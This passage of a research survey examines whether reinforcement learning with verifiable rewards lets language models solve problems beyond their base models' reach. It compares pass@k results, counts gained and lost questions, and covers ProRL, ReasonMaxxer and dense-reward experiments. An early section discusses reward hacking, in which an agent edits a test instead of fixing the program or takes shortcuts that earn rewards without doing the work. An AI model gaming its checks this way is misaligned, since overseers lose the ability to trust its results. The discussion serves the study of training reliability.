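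Wrong answer keys add a different kind of error. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), which trains models on reformulated versions of hard problems, warns that some problems a model never solves are unsolvable. Suppose 2% of answer keys are wrong and the model fails every attempt at 10% of the other problems. If no attempt matches a wrong key, problems with wrong keys make up about 17% of those the model never solves. Selecting the hardest problems can therefore increase the share of errors in the data. The effect on training seems to depend on the model, since bad data hurt Llama more than Qwen in these experiments.

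Agent tasks give a model more ways to earn a reward without doing the work. An agent that can edit files might change a test instead of fixing the program. Such tasks can require a lot of selection. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with 14,399 environments for agents that work through a computer's command line. GPT-5.4 judges flagged flawed environments, and a reference agent then tested whether the rest were solvable. About 3,500, roughly a quarter, passed both checks. Some of the others failed only because they were too hard, and a flawed environment doesn't necessarily reward cheating, so the rejection rate isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat.

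Even if a model rarely cheats on ordinary attempts, shortcuts can earn most of the rewards on a hard problem. If the model solves a problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts, a shortcut that works once in 1,000 would earn about ten times as many rewards. The condition that wrong routes are rarely rewarded is therefore hardest to meet on the problems furthest out of the base model's reach. It is partly met for mathematics with open-ended answers and for code with thorough tests. Whether it is met for long agent tasks is not known.

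### What frontier developers don't disclose

Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish enough about training for others to check these conditions. The most important missing figure is how often the model solved each training problem just before reinforcement learning began. Without it, we can't tell whether the model was already solving those problems occasionally or not at all. Outsiders usually can't measure this themselves because they don't have access to that version of the model.

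They also lack details on the composition of the mid-training data and the spread of difficulty within each subject. A model might seem to learn a new method during reinforcement learning when it had already seen hundreds of worked examples of it in mid-training. Developers also don't usually disclose how often training supplied partial solutions, or how many rewarded attempts a careful reader would reject.

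For mathematics and code, researchers can partly work around this by sampling repeatedly from open base models. For long agent tasks, even developers may find the base success rate hard to estimate. If each attempt takes an hour, measuring a success rate near one in 10,000 takes at least tens of thousands of hours of agent time per task.

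## Do trained reasoning models solve what their base models cannot sample?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by sampling base models and their trained versions many times on the same problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Some trained models were nearly 30% ahead at one attempt, and their base models still overtook them.

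Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models produce known solutions more reliably, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning and narrows the range of problems they can solve.

They also checked for lucky answers by reading responses to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one response with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. At least on these few problems, the base models mostly did not succeed by luck alone.

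When the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version cross, the trained model must have become worse at some problems, but it may still have learned to solve others that the base model cannot. Suppose a base model solves 90 of 100 problems with probability 2% per attempt and has no chance on the other ten. After training, it always solves 70 of the 90 and five of the ten, and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 75% at every $k$. The base model scores 1.8% at $k=1$ and about 89.5% at $k=256$, so the curves cross even though the trained model solves five problems that the base model cannot.

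### Counting gained and lost problems

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity by comparing the two models question by question. A question counts as gained if only the trained model produces an accepted answer within a fixed number of attempts, and as lost if only the base model does. In mathematics, they drew 8,192 samples per question from models with up to 7 billion parameters and 4,096 from those with 14 billion. In other subjects, they drew 1,024 or 2,048. They used only 256 for OLMo-2.

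| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
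| OVR 7B (maths with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but some of these changes are sampling noise, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has about a 1 in 11,800 chance of solving a question on each attempt, 8,192 attempts will include a success half the time. Comparing that model with itself would show the question as gained a quarter of the time and lost a quarter of the time. Noise adds equally to gains and losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could easily explain 16 against 23, and because of it, a handful of gains doesn't prove that training brought even one question within reach.

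The raw counts also skew towards losses because the base models had solved far more questions than they had missed. ProRL's base model, for example, had already solved 91% of the mathematics questions. Over all subjects, the second version of ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions its base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it hadn't, so the rates of loss and gain were almost equal. Some of the unsolved questions probably couldn't be learned through any amount of reasoning practice, since they include hundreds of factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark.

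Lucky guesses become a serious problem with this many attempts. A program that guessed uniformly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 99.97% chance of hitting the right one within 8,192 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that tries many different answers is more likely to hit the right one by luck. On AIME 2024, ProRL's training reduced the spread of final answers from the equivalent of about nine equally common answers to between three and four. The first version of the ProRL model solved 83.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 93.3% for its base model. Some of that drop may be due to the trained model making fewer lucky guesses.

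On one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same ProRL model lost 21 problems and gained 10. Guessing can't explain these losses, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

### ProRL on tasks its base model almost never solves

ProRL (2025) trains models for much longer than usual. It combines GRPO with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, the remedy for coverage collapse discussed earlier. People often cite it as evidence that RLVR can extend a model's abilities. *The Invisible Leash?* shares four of its eight authors with ProRL.

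The counts above leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of artificial puzzles that ProRL trained on. The base model often had very little success on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues tested them separately, and the last two columns of the table use the largest number of attempts they report for each task.

| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Base, 128 attempts | ProRL, 128 attempts | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
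|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 32% | 100% | 100% (8,192) | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 0% | 88% | 25% | 100% | 90% (4,096) | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 19% | 29% | 35% (16,384) | 49% |
| One-dimensional ARC | 1% | 4% | 35% | 56% | 57% (2,048) | 68% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 30% | 30% | 40% (1,024) | 30% |

The graph-colouring results depend heavily on the definition of "feasible". If a problem counts as out of reach after the base model fails 128 times, training brought roughly three quarters of these problems within reach, and the trained model solved most of them on its first attempt. If the limit is 4,096 attempts, only a tenth were out of reach before training. On Boxnet, ProRL kept its lead even at 16,384 attempts.

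Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could already perform many of the separate operations in these tasks but rarely combined them into a complete solution. That would be the same mechanism as in the 20-step example, but they didn't measure the accuracy of individual steps in these tasks.

Training also taught the model to follow the checker's format. The base model often wrote correct answers in a form that the standard checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats before their comparison. Without such corrections, part of the gain on these tasks can come from formatting alone.

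ProRL's base model was also unusual in that DeepSeek had already distilled it from R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures what more reinforcement learning adds to a model that had already learned from R1's outputs.

### Why training loses solutions, and whether it finds them later

In idealised training, a model shouldn't lose the ability to solve any problem its base model could solve. As noted earlier, with rewards of 0 and 1, training on a single prompt without a KL penalty can't make a correct answer less likely. Wu and colleagues show the same for the exact optimum with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the base model answers correctly with probability $c$, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}/(1-c+c\,e^{1/\beta})$, which is at least 1. When a real model does lose this ability, the cause must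 be something these calculations leave out, such as updates on one question that change answers to another, or noise from estimating updates with few samples.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes that losses come early in training and gains come later. The losses arise as in coverage collapse, because training at first strengthens a common token with a good reward and hardly affects a rare token with a better one. Once the common token dominates, the average reward is close to that token's reward. Whenever the model samples the rare token, it then gets a reward clearly above the average, which raises the rare token's probability and lowers the common token's.

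The second stage happens in the paper's three-action example, but there the rare action earns a higher reward than the common one. If both earned 1, as two correct answers do under a binary checker, neither would have an advantage over the other once the wrong action had disappeared. The paper argues that the weights used in practical algorithms create differences between correct responses, but it's not clear that they would favour rare solutions. Even with graded rewards, the second stage can take exponentially many steps to begin, as in the coverage-collapse theorem.

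Measurements during real training don't show the predicted order either. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training with DAPO. On AIME 2025, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 70% to 73% and then fell to 67%. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, the share fell from 88% to 80%. Between steps 30 and 300, gained problems on OlympiadBench fell from 13 to 5, and lost problems rose from 22 to 61. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach a later stage, and ProRL's developers argue that other studies stopped too early. But ProRL trained for much longer and still lost several times as many questions as it gained.

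*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* also tests a version of GRPO that trains only on responses with below-average rewards. Making wrong responses less likely spreads probability over the alternatives without favouring the correct responses already sampled. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model and ordinary GRPO each solved 14. The gain is large, but some of it may come from lucky guesses, because the method also made the model's outputs more varied, and guessing uniformly at random would get each AIME answer right within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

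In the same experiments, the model trained with ordinary GRPO matched the base model at 256 attempts on AIME 2025 and beat it on AIME 2024, so base models don't always overtake trained ones. The paper's two multiple-choice tests add little evidence at 256 attempts, because the base model scored 100% on both, as random guessing almost certainly would.

### Matching reinforcement learning without it

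If RLVR only makes existing solutions more reliable, a method that uses less compute might do the same. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) first measured how much RLVR changes a model's token choices. They had base models solve mathematics problems and compared each token with the trained version's top choice at that position. The two differed at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. At those positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it ranked about second.

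They then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and the base model reached exactly the same accuracy as the trained one. This was guaranteed, because both models always took their most likely token, so replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's response. The match is therefore weak evidence that these few choices cause the whole improvement, though they interpret it as proof. Random substitutions didn't help, which is more informative.

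Small changes at individual tokens can add up to a response that the base model would almost never write. In a 1,000-token solution, changing 2% of positions means 20 different choices. If the base model gave each of the trained model's choices a probability of 0.3, it would make all 20 about once in 29 billion attempts. Its chance of solving the problem could be higher, because it might use other words or another route. So we can't tell from the token changes alone whether the base model could feasibly have sampled a solution.

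Akgül and colleagues used their findings to design ReasonMaxxer. It draws 20 responses to each of 150 problems and keeps 50 on which some responses succeed and others fail. It then trains once on this fixed set, mainly changing the model's predictions at tokens where the base model was uncertain. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and estimated training costs.

| Base model | Before training | Best RL-trained version | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of that RL version | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
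|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% | 28.2% | $200 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% | $6,300 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 43.6% | 44.0% | $103,000 | $25 |

This is strong evidence that large gains in single-attempt accuracy don't require finding new solutions, since every correct response in the training set came from the base model. Calling the method free of reinforcement learning is more debatable, because it weights responses by the same normalised advantage as GRPO and differs mainly in drawing no new samples after training begins. Much of the gain depended on penalising wrong answers. When ReasonMaxxer trained only on correct responses, the smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 29.8% to 39.8%, compared with 50.2% for the full method.

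Some of the other comparisons look less reliable. Akgül and colleagues report 43.6% on MATH-500 for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, while Wu and colleagues measured 85.0%. A shorter response limit could explain the lower score, and in that case a method could raise it a lot just by helping the model finish within the limit.

Karan and Du's sampling method, described in the background section, came close to GRPO without any training. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes changes to a sample and accepts or rejects them according to their probability. Its success suggests that, on that benchmark, much of GRPO's effect was to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely under the base model.

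Neither result shows what training does on problems the base model can't solve. ReasonMaxxer discards those problems before training, and its tests measure only single-attempt accuracy.

### When the base model starts near zero

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed the starting success rate directly. They first used supervised training to make a particular film quotation more likely in one copy of each model and less likely in another. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models to produce the quotation, giving a reward only when the whole quotation appeared.

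| Model | Unmodified: before RL | Unmodified: after RL | Boosted: before RL | Boosted: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The copies with the suppressed quotation started at 0% and stayed there. The one-prompt argument applies here because no easier task could teach the model part of the answer. The result is therefore not evidence about whether learning to solve easy problems helps a model learn to solve hard ones.

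Clay and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. An outcome reward raised its success rate only from 3.9% to 10.2%. A denser reward, in which another language model gave credit for reaching any of five key steps in the known solution, raised it to 92.2%. For the quotation, a reward based on the number of wrong characters raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%.

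They conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, since success rates of 0.5% and 4% are high enough for repeated sampling to find correct answers easily. The AIME model that started at 0% still never gave the correct answer under the dense reward, although its partial credit rose. The reward also contained a lot of information about the answer, because someone had to know that problem's solution to define the five steps.

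In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a much larger change, starting from zero. They built DELTA, a set of artificial programming tasks that includes puzzles based on the 2010 game Manufactoria. The model must write a program, in a language invented for the study, that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. In the main experiment's puzzles, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given colour pattern and reject all others.

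Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures, its average success rate was below about one in 4,300 with 95% confidence. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues got training to work in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded each program according to the share of tests it passed. The model improved by this measure, but it still almost never wrote a fully correct program.
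2. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The model probably learned more during the long plateau than its success rate suggests. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 programs. Even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have given the model about 35 correct programs to learn from. All the puzzles belonged to one family, so a method discovered on one could help with the others, much as the relay theorem assumes.

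This is among the clearest cases of a language model learning to solve problems that a realistic number of base-model samples would not solve. Training on the binary outcome reward from the start failed, so that reward alone was not enough. The warm-up added information by showing how close each wrong program was to passing. A search with the base model could use the same scores by keeping the best programs and asking for improvements, but Sun and colleagues compared their model only with plain repeated sampling.

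In other DELTA tasks, trained models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on some new combinations, but poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

### What a frontier model's result would have to show

When a frontier model produces a difficult proof, we can't tell from the proof alone whether the model could have found it before reinforcement learning. Testing this requires giving the earlier version the same problem, with the same tools and a comparable number of attempts. Even if that version failed thousands of times, the failures would only put an upper limit on its success rate. For closed models, usually only the developers can run this test.

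The number of attempts behind the published result also matters. If a system used repeated sampling, generating thousands of candidate proofs and keeping one that passed a checker, its chance of success on each attempt may have been very low. A base model given the same number of attempts might also have found a proof.
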